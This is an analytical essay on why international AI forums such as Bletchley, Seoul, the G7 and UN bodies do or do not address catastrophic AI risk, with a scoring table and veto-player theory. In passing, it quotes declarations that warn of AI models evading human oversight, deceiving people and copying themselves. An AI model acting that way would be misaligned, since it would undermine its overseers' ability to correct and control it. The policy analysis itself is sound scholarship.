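# Why some international forums take up catastrophic AI risk and others avoid it

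## The forums, the risk and what it means to take it up

Governments work together on artificial intelligence (AI) in many forums, from summit series to treaty bodies. Some forums have taken up catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Others have kept to trustworthy AI, economic development or human rights.

The split was visible by late 2023. On 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Two weeks later, the leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies, met in San Francisco. Ten of the members listed in Andina's *APEC leaders jointly agree to Golden Gate Declaration*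 (2023) had been at Bletchley, including the United States and China. In their declaration, the leaders of APEC (2023) wrote about trade, food security, corruption and "digital technology", but did not mention AI.

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is harder to explain, because it worked only on AI. Its ministers met in New Delhi that December, led by Japan, India and France, which had all attended the Bletchley summit. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* lists disinformation, unemployment, unfairness, and threats to personal data and human rights. It acknowledges the Bletchley Declaration but omits its warning about potential catastrophic harm.

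### Which risks count

AI could cause catastrophic harm in two main ways. One is misuse, in which somebody uses an AI system to build a biological or chemical weapon or to carry out a very large cyberattack. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Evidence on the two routes differs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey that grew out of the Bletchley summit, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Loss of control is more contested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found such scenarios only weakly plausible, but recommended that governments keep monitoring the capabilities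 that would make them possible. Governments can take up a risk that some researchers think unlikely, whether or not they are right to do so.

Experts classify these dangers differently. Bengio and colleagues put loss of control under "malfunctions", next to ordinary unreliability, and weapons under "malicious use". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, has a separate class of "catastrophic and existential risks", which consists mainly of loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Misuse and crime are in another class. A warning about AI-designed pathogens could fall into either class, so what counts as catastrophic risk has to depend on the scale of the harm, whatever label the drafters chose.

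That test excludes bias, loss of privacy and job losses. These can do serious damage, but governments can work on them for years without discussing mass death or loss of control. Bengio and colleagues similarly dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from their 2026 edition, partly to avoid duplicating a new United Nations (UN) scientific panel, though they kept effects on the labour market. Battlefield use of AI is also a separate subject, which governments discuss in dedicated settings such as the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh exclude it too.

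### Who belongs and who sets the agenda

The forums fall into seven rough types.

| Type | Example | Who belongs | Who sets the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation summit | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | Governments the host invites, with companies and researchers alongside | The host government |
| Club of rich democracies | G7 | Seven advanced economies, with the EU taking part | The country holding that year's presidency |
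| Universal UN body | UN General Assembly | Every UN member state | States that sponsor resolutions, with UN officials pressing topics of their own |
| Regional body | African Union | The states of one region | Member states and the permanent commission |
| Grouping of emerging economies | BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa | States the existing members admit | That year's chair |
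| Technical network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | National AI safety institutes and similar offices | The member institutes and their governments |
| Bilateral channel | US–China AI dialogue | Two governments | Both, by agreement |

Companies, academics and campaigners attend many of these meetings, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined the main forums and concluded that states have the final say over the agenda, the negotiation and the follow-up. Japan, Italy and Canada brought AI into the G7's work during their presidencies between 2016 and 2018. At the UN, the Secretary-General and the agencies have more influence over the choice of topics, but only states initiated the General Assembly's resolutions on AI.

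Even within one type of forum, members can disagree about their job. The technical network, first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes a Korean institute whose remit includes loss of control. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence*.

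These bodies form what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with none in charge of the others. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, trace the term to Raustiala and Victor in 2004 and cite an earlier inventory of more than a hundred institutions in the AI field. A government can therefore choose where to raise an issue. In the same month that APEC's leaders published a declaration that didn't mention AI, the American and Chinese presidents met in San Francisco and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 the two governments announced a new dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

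Guey and colleagues coded fifteen institutions and texts for the emphasis each places on a set of principles, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. BRICS scores +2.0, the Bletchley summit −1.0 and the Council of Europe's AI convention −1.5. The index suits their purpose of placing a new organisation that China proposed in 2025 among existing ones. It cannot show which forums take up catastrophic risk, because it counts rights and safety together. The Council of Europe's convention, which is built around human rights, therefore scores closer to the rights-and-safety end than the Bletchley summit, which warned of catastrophe. Coverage of catastrophic risk needs a separate measure, based on the gravest risk that a forum's texts name and the work that its members set up.

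### How a topic reaches a text

A meeting usually produces an outcome document, which is a declaration, resolution or statement that it adopts in its members' name. A topic must pass through several stages to appear in that document, and it can drop out at any of them.

The process starts with a draft. At a summit, the host normally writes it. A diplomat told Natorski that the Netherlands prepared and negotiated the joint commitment for the 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague before the delegates arrived. Standing bodies may call on outside experts, and they often have a secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare meetings, drafts and reports. For the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, an informal group from government, industry, trade unions and academia wrote an input document, which government committees then reworked. One government representative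 told Natorski that the chair had steered the talks towards something the United States could accept. This account comes from a single anonymous interview, but that kind of influence would not be visible in the finished principles.

Drafters also work within a mandate, the tasks and subjects that a body's founders or members have authorised it to deal with. A mandate may be tight or vague, and vagueness brings its own problems. Natorski lists an unclear mandate among the troubles that led GPAI to integrate more closely with the OECD in 2024.

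Then the governments negotiate, often in private. The states drafting an AI convention at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, shut observers out of the most sensitive stage because the United States did not want its positions made public. UN members were still amending their 2024 Pact for the Future, which includes a Global Digital Compact, on the day they approved it.

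Forums commonly adopt texts by consensus, which means a text passes only if no member objects. GPAI's ministers reached consensus on their New Delhi declaration after about five hours (Dixit, 2023, *GPAI member countries unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration on AI*). Chatham House, the London policy institute, warns that consensus at the UN pulls negotiations on AI towards the lowest common denominator. Consensus texts are also limited as evidence, because they show what no member was prepared to block but not which members wanted more.

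If members cannot agree on a text, the presiding country can issue a chair's statement, a summary on its own authority that members need not approve line by line. The statement is not binding, but it may keep on record a subject that members could not agree on. A forum can also publish both an agreed declaration and a chair's statement, as APEC did in San Francisco. At invitation summits, a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign, and the host can publish it with the signatures it has.

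### Four readings of silence

The classic work on missing topics is *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. They argued that their colleagues looked for power only where people openly made decisions. People can also exercise power by upholding values and procedural rules that keep an issue from coming up. Bachrach and Baratz pointed to Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, where a citizens' commission neither started proposals nor vetoed the mayor's. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was weak. They replied that the commission might just as plausibly have been so strong that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose.

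*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defined nondecision-making as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. One of its examples closely resembles diplomacy. School administrators in a small American town had real grievances, but rural values dominated and the town settled everything by unanimous vote. The administrators kept quiet, so nobody had to vote them down.

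The obvious objection is that a nondecision is a non-event and therefore hard to observe. Bachrach and Baratz answered that a researcher can still find the suppressed grievance and the rules and habits that suppress it. They also distinguished a nondecision from a decision not to act, which happens after an issue has come up. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) raised a better objection, that the concept confuses covert control by particular people with a general bias in the system. This matters for AI forums because the record looks the same whether a host strikes loss of control from the programme or a delegation never thinks of raising it.

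It therefore helps to separate four readings of a forum's silence on catastrophic AI risk.

Inability means that some members wanted to include the subject but could not get the others to agree. The best evidence is a series of drafts in which the language appears and is later removed. A chair's statement that includes what the declaration omits would also be evidence, as would delegates' accounts of an objection.

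A forum may lack the authority to take up catastrophic AI risk because the subject lies outside its mandate. Evidence for this would come from its founding terms and any record of officials declining the topic or referring it elsewhere. If so, its silence should also last through changes of chair and political mood, and end when members widen the mandate.

Deliberate exclusion happens before negotiations, when whoever controls the agenda keeps the subject off it. Drafts can't be used to detect this because the subject never appears in them. Better evidence would be a refused request to discuss the subject, a programme that drops the previous year's session on it, or a text that changes when the host changes but the members stay the same. Exclusion also includes cases where delegates held back because they feared a particular government's reaction, provided someone can show that this was the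 reason.

The last possibility is that members cared more about other things and nobody blocked the topic. If so, the same governments should also say little about catastrophe in national strategies and speeches, where no partner can veto a sentence. This explanation is easy to misuse, since priorities depend partly on who has taken part in the discussions. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) notes that only one African country takes part in the network of safety institutes, and that Africa accounts for less than 0.5 percent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. An African text about development probably reflects both a settled preference and the governments' limited part in discussions of advanced AI held elsewhere.

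The 2023 cases show how much can be inferred about a forum's reasons without drafts or interviews. The American and Chinese presidents were arranging AI talks in the same city as the APEC meeting, so indifference on their part doesn't explain APEC's silence. An economic mandate might well have kept the leaders from addressing weapons and loss of control, but it doesn't explain why they left out AI even as a matter of trade or jobs. At GPAI, lack of authority seems a weak explanation because the ministers discussed harms from AI at some length. They also cited Bletchley, which rules out ignorance. The remaining explanations are inability, exclusion and different priorities, and the declaration alone is not enough to choose among them.

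Five explanations for the wider pattern are in play:

- Membership and consensus rules: the more varied a forum's members and the easier it is for one of them to block a text, the less likely the gravest language is to survive.
- Mandates and secretariats: governments take up catastrophic risk where the founding terms leave room for it and permanent staff keep it on the agenda.
- Access of AI safety researchers: the subject enters a text when specialists in it can reach the people who draft.
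- The preferences of the United States and China: forums go as far as the two leading AI powers want, or will tolerate.
- The presence of frontier developers: companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, affect by taking part whether governments discuss the dangers of those models.

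## What each forum said and did, 2023 to 2026

Each forum's coverage of catastrophic AI risk needs two scores, one for what its members say and one for what they do. Members can warn of catastrophe and set up nothing, or fund years of technical work under a bland title.

The scale for words runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: the text names no risk from AI.
- 1: it mentions risk in general, or ordinary harms such as bias, or calls for "trustworthy AI".
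- 2: it names severe or catastrophic harm, or misuse that could kill on a mass scale.
- 3: it names loss of control.

The scale for work runs from 0 to 2:

- 0: the forum set up nothing.
- 1: it held a one-off meeting or made a pledge.
- 2: it started continuing work, such as a regular report, a network or a reporting scheme.

APEC's leaders left AI out of their 2023 declaration and score 0 for both words and actions. A month later, GPAI's ministers listed only ordinary harms, which gives them a score of 1 for words.

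Loss of control is at the top because it is further from what diplomats usually agree on, not because it would be worse than an engineered pandemic. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers could cite the two weapons conventions and a Security Council resolution when they addressed AI that could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. They had no treaty to cite for AI that could "evade human oversight", and they called for more empirical data.

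Throughout, each score is based on the gravest wording in a text that members adopted, or in a document they issued with it. Speeches do not count. Many texts call for human oversight, but proposing that remedy does not count as warning that people might lose it. Vague wording is scored on its plain meaning, whatever the drafters may have intended. Continuing work scores 2 only if its brief is wide enough to include severe harm. A permanent programme on bias or privacy alone scores 1.

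### Two declarations scored step by step

Bletchley's top score is less obvious than it looks. The declaration published by the UK government first lists issues that score 1, including fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. The list also includes "appropriate human oversight", which doesn't affect the score because it is a remedy. In the next paragraph, the governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, which raises the score to 2.

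The declaration scores 3 because of the phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The governments listed these issues beside "intentional misuse" as one of two sources of substantial risk. A few lines later they wrote that catastrophic harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional", and the only unintentional source they had mentioned was the issues of control. They used that phrase again when they asked developers to measure and mitigate dangerous capabilities. These passages suggest that "issues", though a mild word, covers more than ordinary malfunctions. A coder who wants a plain statement that people might be unable to stop an AI system would still score the declaration 2.

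The signatories resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). This is continuing work on severe harm, so the score for work is 2.

In their statement, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit explicitly listed ways a model might escape oversight: getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, and replicating and adapting without human approval. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit. The statement scores 3 for words and 2 for work.

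The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi, does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". It comes closest to these topics in a half-sentence saying that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

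The best score is probably 1, because the participants called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and the scale gives trustworthy AI a 1. A coder could also defend a 0, since the participants named no risk, or even a 2, if "security aspects" was diplomatic shorthand for weapons and cyberattacks. But 2 is too generous, because a reader who did not already have those dangers in mind would not find them in that phrase.

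The AI Impact Summit participants recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. It may well last, but the participants described it as voluntary and non-binding and did not commit to running it. The passage describing it also does not refer to severe harm. A score of 1 for work seems fair, though somebody who counts any lasting platform would give it 2.

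### The wording of the standing bodies

Almost every intergovernmental text on AI pairs opportunities with risks. Natorski treats this pairing as one of three habits of multilateral writing on AI, along with announcing a new era and presenting AI as inevitable. The pairing is nearly always enough for a score of 1, but a text has to specify the risks to score higher.

The G7 took up catastrophic AI risk in October 2023, although its most prominent text, the leaders' statement issued under Japan's presidency (G7, 2023), gives little sign of it. The statement mentions only "the need to manage risks" and to protect individuals, society, the rule of law and democratic values, which on its own would score 1. But the leaders also welcomed two G7 documents from the Hiroshima AI Process. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* builds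 on the OECD's AI principles. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* provides voluntary guidance for the organisations that build the most advanced models.

In the code, the G7 asks developers to give attention to offensive cyber capabilities, the risk of models "making copies of themselves", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the chance that AI lowers the barriers to making weapons. The code scores 3 rather than 2 because it includes self-replication, which other sources connect with loss of control. As Scholefield and colleagues note, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 lists autonomous replication among the capabilities associated with loss of control, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also place self-replication beside loss of control. A program that copies itself, as computer worms did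 decades ago, is not necessarily out of control. The score is a closer call than Seoul's because the G7 named the capability but did not spell out its consequence.

The G7's work scores 2. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes a four-part framework: the principles, the code, an OECD report on generative AI, and cooperation on projects. The OECD later added a scheme under which companies report publicly on how they apply the code.

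The UN General Assembly kept its wording general in two resolutions and a compact in 2024. In March, it adopted resolution 78/265, led by the United States, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In the passage Natorski quotes, member states warned that "improper or malicious" design and use "could pose potential risks and challenges". They mostly meant wider digital divides, discrimination and damage to the information people rely on, though they also mentioned accidents and malicious actors. The resolution scores 1 because it doesn't address severity.

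China led resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted in July. It deals with capacity-building, which in UN usage means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. Risk is a minor theme. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Nothing in either text shows that governments had discussed catastrophe at Bletchley a few months before.

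The Global Digital Compact, which member states annexed to the Pact for the Future that September, is more suggestive in referring to "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". "Humanity" hints at scale, and the unknown risks could be of any kind. But the Compact describes no harm and moves on to sustainable development and human rights. It scores 1 under the rule on vague words, though it is the strongest candidate in the set for a higher score.

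The Compact did lead to continuing work. Member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, and set up both by resolution in 2025. The panel's task is to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military field. Its founding terms allow it to report on engineered pathogens or loss of control, so the Assembly scores 2 for work, but they don't require it to, and it might spend its time on the labour market instead.

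The other global bodies kept to narrower subjects. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Its principle that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems" limits what people should delegate, but does not suggest that they might lose control of the systems. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications networks, develops technical standards and runs the yearly AI for Good summit. Guey and colleagues describe its mandate as centred on closing the digital divide.

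The OECD and the Council of Europe, both mainly Western bodies, also stay at 1 for words. When OECD governments revised their AI principles in 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down systems that risk "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour". This comes close to addressing loss of control, but the clause describes a remedy and doesn't specify how severe the harm must be. The Council of Europe's convention addresses threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

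The *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, is voluntary advice, largely for organisations that design or deploy AI. It recommends principles such as fairness, transparency, security and "human-centricity", and helps companies decide how closely a person should supervise a given system. A later edition on generative AI covers false or misleading output, deepfakes, fraud, breaches of privacy and copyright, and bias. This advice could help a bank or a hospital, but it would be of little use to a government worried about a model that helps to design a pathogen. Malaysia promoted a regional AI safety network while it chaired ASEAN in 2025, which could raise ASEAN's score for work if the network's brief extends to severe harm.

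The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is mainly a development plan. Its areas of focus include capturing AI's benefits, building skills and infrastructure, attracting investment, and minimising risks. These risks include bias, inequality, threats to rights and to African cultures, and dangers to peace and security. Guey and colleagues gave the strategy their highest mark for emphasis on the global divide in AI capacity, and gave ASEAN's guide a middling one. The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, from a 2025 summit, refers to AI's "transformative potential" and "the exponential pace of development and adoption", as quoted by Natorski. The pace of AI can support an argument for catching up as easily as a warning about extreme risks.

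BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They wanted governance to centre on the UN, respect national sovereignty, give developing countries a fair share of the technology and "mitigate potential risks". India took over the chair in 2026 and also hosted the AI Impact Summit that year.

G20 leaders met in New Delhi in September 2023 and favoured an approach to AI that "takes into account the risks associated with the use of AI". The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, but the leaders' summit is in mid-December, so there is no 2026 leaders' declaration yet.

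Two months later, governments at Bletchley repeated the G20's stock sentence on AI's benefits and risks almost word for word and added a paragraph on frontier AI.

The network of AI safety institutes describes its aims in general terms but does technical work. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU undertook to "advance the science of AI safety". This wording scores 1 because "safety" could mean nearly anything. But the institutes test advanced models, and the remits of individual members extend to weapons and loss of control. In the same week, ministers at the summit planned for the institutes to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on safety testing guidelines. The network scores 2 for work.

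### The scores

In the table, quotation marks enclose exact wording from the texts, and entries without them are paraphrases. The G7 row covers 2023, and the Security Council row ends in 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

| Forum | Date | Gravest wording found | Words | Work | Shown in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | Nov 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "issues of control" | 3 | 2 | Bletchley Declaration, UK government |
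| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | "evade human oversight" | 3 | 2 | Ministerial statement, AI Seoul Summit |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | Feb 2025 | "risks of AI to information integrity" | 1 | 1 | Summit statement |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Feb 2026 | "potential security aspects" | 1 | 1 | Summit declaration, AI Impact Summit |
| G7 | Oct 2023 | Weapons risks; models "making copies of themselves" | 3 | 2 | Hiroshima code of conduct, G7 |
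| G20 | Sept 2023 | "risks associated with the use of AI" | 1 | 1 | New Delhi leaders' declaration |
| OECD | May 2024 | "undue harm"; "undesired behaviour" | 1 | 2 | Revised AI principles |
| Council of Europe | Sept 2024 | Threats to human rights and democracy | 1 | 1 | Framework convention on AI |
| UN General Assembly | 2024–2025 | "new risks for humanity" | 1 | 2 | Global Digital Compact; resolution 79/325 |
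| UN Security Council | 2023–2025 | No resolution on AI; speakers raised catastrophic risk | 0 | 1 | Records of meetings on AI |
| UNESCO | Nov 2021 | No "life and death decisions" for AI | 1 | 1 | Recommendation on AI ethics |
| ITU | 2023–2025 | Trustworthy AI and technical standards | 1 | 1 | AI for Good summits |
| ASEAN | 2024–2025 | Deepfakes, fraud and bias | 1 | 1 | Guide and its generative AI edition |
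| African Union | 2024 | Bias, inequality, dangers to peace and security | 1 | 1 | Continental strategy |
| BRICS | July 2025 | "mitigate potential risks" | 1 | 1 | Rio de Janeiro leaders' texts |
| Network of AI safety institutes | From May 2024 | "the science of AI safety" | 1 | 2 | Statement of intent, AI Seoul Summit |

### Why existing maps do not answer the question

Scholars have mapped these institutions in more detail than a sixteen-row table allows. In the largest effort, *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), the political scientists Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred AI governance bodies. Guey and colleagues, who built on this work, summarise its main results: the field has no hierarchy, it is concentrated in Europe, and many of its bodies do similar jobs.

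In an earlier conference version, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith tracked the scale, diversity, density and hierarchy of the regime complex between 2015 and 2024 to describe how one comes into being. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) goes on to compare AI with other problems that cross borders.

These questions concern how institutions are arranged. A body that works on hiring bias and one that works on biological weapons will look the same on a structural map if they have the same legal form, number of members and links to neighbouring bodies. The findings still matter here because, if many forums do similar jobs, members of any one of them can plausibly reply that another is dealing with catastrophic risk.

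Natorski reviews other schemes that classify AI initiatives by who started them, whether their rules are binding, whether they deal with military or civilian uses, and whether they are new or belong to an older organisation, but none of these schemes uses the severity of the harm.

The index by Guey and colleagues comes closer because it codes what the institutions value, but it too fails to separate forums that warn of catastrophic risk from those that don't. It gives GPAI and the Bletchley summit identical scores, although GPAI's ministers left out Bletchley's warning. The G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's convention also score the same, although only the G7 listed weapons and self-copying models as risks.

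### The pattern to be explained

Of the sixteen forums, Bletchley, Seoul and the G7 score 3 for words. Twelve score 1, none scores 2, and the Security Council scores 0.

Wherever governments named severe harm, such as AI-assisted weapons, they also mentioned loss of control, at least obliquely. This is surprising because existing treaties ought to make it much easier to warn about weapons alone. The main hurdle seems to be getting a forum to discuss frontier AI as a distinct problem, since forums that do so tend to raise both dangers.

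All three high scores date from between October 2023 and May 2024. No later text in the table scores above 1 for words, whether it comes from a universal body, a regional one or a summit. The summit series fell from 3 at Bletchley and Seoul to 1 in Paris and New Delhi.

Nearly all the governments that warned of catastrophe at Bletchley in 2023 also endorsed the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed it. A wholesale change of participants therefore does not explain the shift away from catastrophic risk, though the 64 other countries that endorsed the declaration may have contributed to it.

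Governments also agreed to different language on catastrophic risk in different forums at about the same time. Japan held the G7 presidency when the group issued its code in October 2023, and six weeks later it helped lead the GPAI meeting that left catastrophic risk out. India joined the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, but the texts from the three meetings it hosted (the G20 and GPAI in 2023 and the AI Impact Summit in 2026) all score 1. If each government had one fixed view of catastrophic risk, that view could not explain these differences unless the setting also affected the texts.

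Six forums score 2 for work, but three of them, the OECD, the General Assembly and the network of institutes, score only 1 for words. No forum combines grave words with no continuing work. Continuing work also survived better than the language did. It seems that members who will not sign a warning may still accept a panel or a testing network, perhaps because technical work commits them to less in public.

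### Where the scores could mislead

The texts a forum adopts are a poor guide to how much attention it gives catastrophic AI risk. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that AI's creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. The Council adopted nothing on AI that day, so it scores 0 for words and ranks below ASEAN on a measure based on texts. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues published a new edition of their safety report in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. Governments had access to its evidence, but the summit's declaration shows no sign of it.

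A strong text also does not mean that its signatories acted at home. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks at the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting risk incidents and sharing near misses.

Scoring each text by its gravest phrase also ignores how much of the text covers the risk. Much of the Bletchley Declaration is about frontier risk, while the G7's item on self-copying models is one line in a list, yet both score 3. Averaging across each text would fix that but create a worse problem, because a long declaration that also covers health, energy and education would score lower than a short one with the same warning.

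The texts also differ in legal force. A summit declaration is easy to sign, whereas a treaty creates legal duties and ministries check every clause. Guey and colleagues raise this difference as a caveat about their own data, since early declarations tend to be broad and mature law tends to be specific. The Council of Europe's convention might therefore score lower than the Bletchley declaration partly because it is a treaty. That can't explain the whole gap, because the BRICS and G20 texts are non-binding, like Bletchley's, and also score 1.

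Another coder could reach different scores. Guey and colleagues released theirs for others to contest and listed formal tests of agreement between coders as a next step. The scores here need the same caution, but the doubtful cases can be rescored. A stricter coder would lower Bletchley and the G7 from 3 to 2, leaving Seoul alone at the top and filling the empty middle of the scale. That would weaken the suggestion that severe misuse and loss of control appear in texts together. A more generous coder might raise the Global Digital Compact to 2, which would put a universal body among the high scorers and move the last strong text from May to September 2024. Neither change would alter the drop between Seoul and New Delhi.

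## Membership, members' priorities and consensus rules

All three forums that named loss of control restricted who could take part. The G7 has seven members, and the hosts of the Bletchley and Seoul summits chose whom to invite. The bodies open to every state, such as the General Assembly and UNESCO, mentioned only risk in general. A large and varied membership that decides by consensus may be unable to agree on a serious warning, even if most members support one.

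The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal set out the classic version of this idea in 1980, writing about fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious programme" applies when states can manage a problem only if all the significant parties agree, and when they judge a proposal purely on its merits. In that case, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

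Hovi and Sprinz explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) that Underdal's law rests on three assumptions: states decide by unanimity or consensus, act on the consequences they expect, and care only about their own gains and losses. If twenty governments want a declaration to warn that people could lose control of AI and one does not, the twenty cannot outvote it. The opposing government gains nothing from pleasing the others, so it has no reason to give way unless they offer something in return. The others will usually accept a weaker sentence rather than have no declaration. Underdal accepted that arguments, side-payments and pressure sometimes move a reluctant state, but he thought the system still favoured whoever opposed new action.

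Agreement depends on how varied a forum's members are as well as how many it has. George Tsebelis, who studied mainly domestic politics, used the term "veto player" for anyone whose consent a change requires. Adding a veto player can make change harder but never easier. The further apart the players' positions are, the fewer changes all of them will prefer to the status quo. On this view, the G7 could write about weapons and self-copying models because its members, seven rich democracies, started with similar positions, while the General Assembly's members were too far apart to do so.

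### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose each member of a forum accepts a given sentence with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all of them accept it is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of members.

| Members | Example | Chance that all accept, at 0.9 each | Chance that all accept, at 0.99 each | Probability each member needs for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
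| 7 | G7 | 48% | 93% | 90.6% |
| 21 | APEC | 11% | 81% | 96.8% |
| 29 | Bletchley summit | 5% | 75% | 97.6% |
| 193 | UN General Assembly | About 1.5 in a billion | 14% | 99.6% |

If each government has a 90 percent chance of accepting a sentence, the sentence has about an even chance of adoption in the G7 and almost none in the Assembly. In practice, diplomats rewrite a sentence until no member objects, and the last column shows how mild it may have to become. For an even chance in the Assembly, each state must have less than a 0.4 percent chance of objecting. The Global Digital Compact's vague "new risks for humanity" is the sort of wording likely to survive.

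At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a sentence about catastrophic harm. If each had a 0.9 chance of accepting it, independently of the others, the odds against agreement would have been about twenty to one. The most likely fault in this calculation is the assumption of independence. Allies consult one another and officials read the same assessments, so a government is more likely to accept a sentence if its partners have.

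At the UN, states often speak in blocs. When the General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, a diplomat from Cyprus spoke for the EU's 27 members and 15 other states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. If each party to a negotiation independently accepted a sentence with probability 0.9, the chance of unanimous agreement would be almost zero with 193 separate states and 35 percent with ten blocs. But if a bloc sets its own position by consensus, its most reluctant member can still hold back the rest.

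Hosts can also choose governments that are likely to agree. If every government at Bletchley had a 0.99 chance of accepting the warning, all of them would have accepted it three times out of four. The chance of agreement would then depend more on which governments were invited than on the consensus rule.

Underdal narrowed his law in 1998, arguing that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even the United States was not pivotal to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which entered into force without it. Most governments at an invitation summit are not pivotal either, since the host can publish the text without them. The consensus rule is therefore much weaker at a summit like Bletchley than in a standing body whose texts need every member's agreement.

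### What happens if nobody agrees

Underdal's law assumes that states will each go their own way if they cannot agree. Hovi and Sprinz object that an existing arrangement often continues, in which case a veto protects it. Their example is the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990. Any permanent member could have blocked the sanctions at the start, but once they were in force, any permanent member could block their removal.

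This may help to explain why continuing work on AI has lasted better than strong language. Governments write a new declaration at each summit, so a warning can disappear without anyone repealing it, as Bletchley's phrase about catastrophic harm had by New Delhi. A panel or a testing network usually continues until its members decide to end it, and members who support it can resist that decision. A government can still withdraw its own staff or money.

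The order of proposals can also affect the outcome under a unanimity rule. Hovi and Sprinz imagine two members who both prefer either of two reforms to no reform, but disagree about which is better. If the stronger reform comes up first, the member who prefers the weaker one vetoes it and waits. If the weaker reform comes up first, the member who prefers the stronger one vetoes it, and the other member then accepts the stronger reform because the only alternative left is no reform.

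This gives some power to whoever drafts a declaration on AI. If the host presents a single text late in the negotiations, each government only has to consider it better than no declaration. Some governments at Bletchley may well have preferred milder wording and signed anyway.

Isolation can also lead a government to compromise. In the 1980s, Britain was the European Community member least willing to accept a directive limiting pollution from large power plants. The other governments compensated Britain's former allies, and Britain eventually made concessions, even though the unanimity rule allowed it to block the directive.

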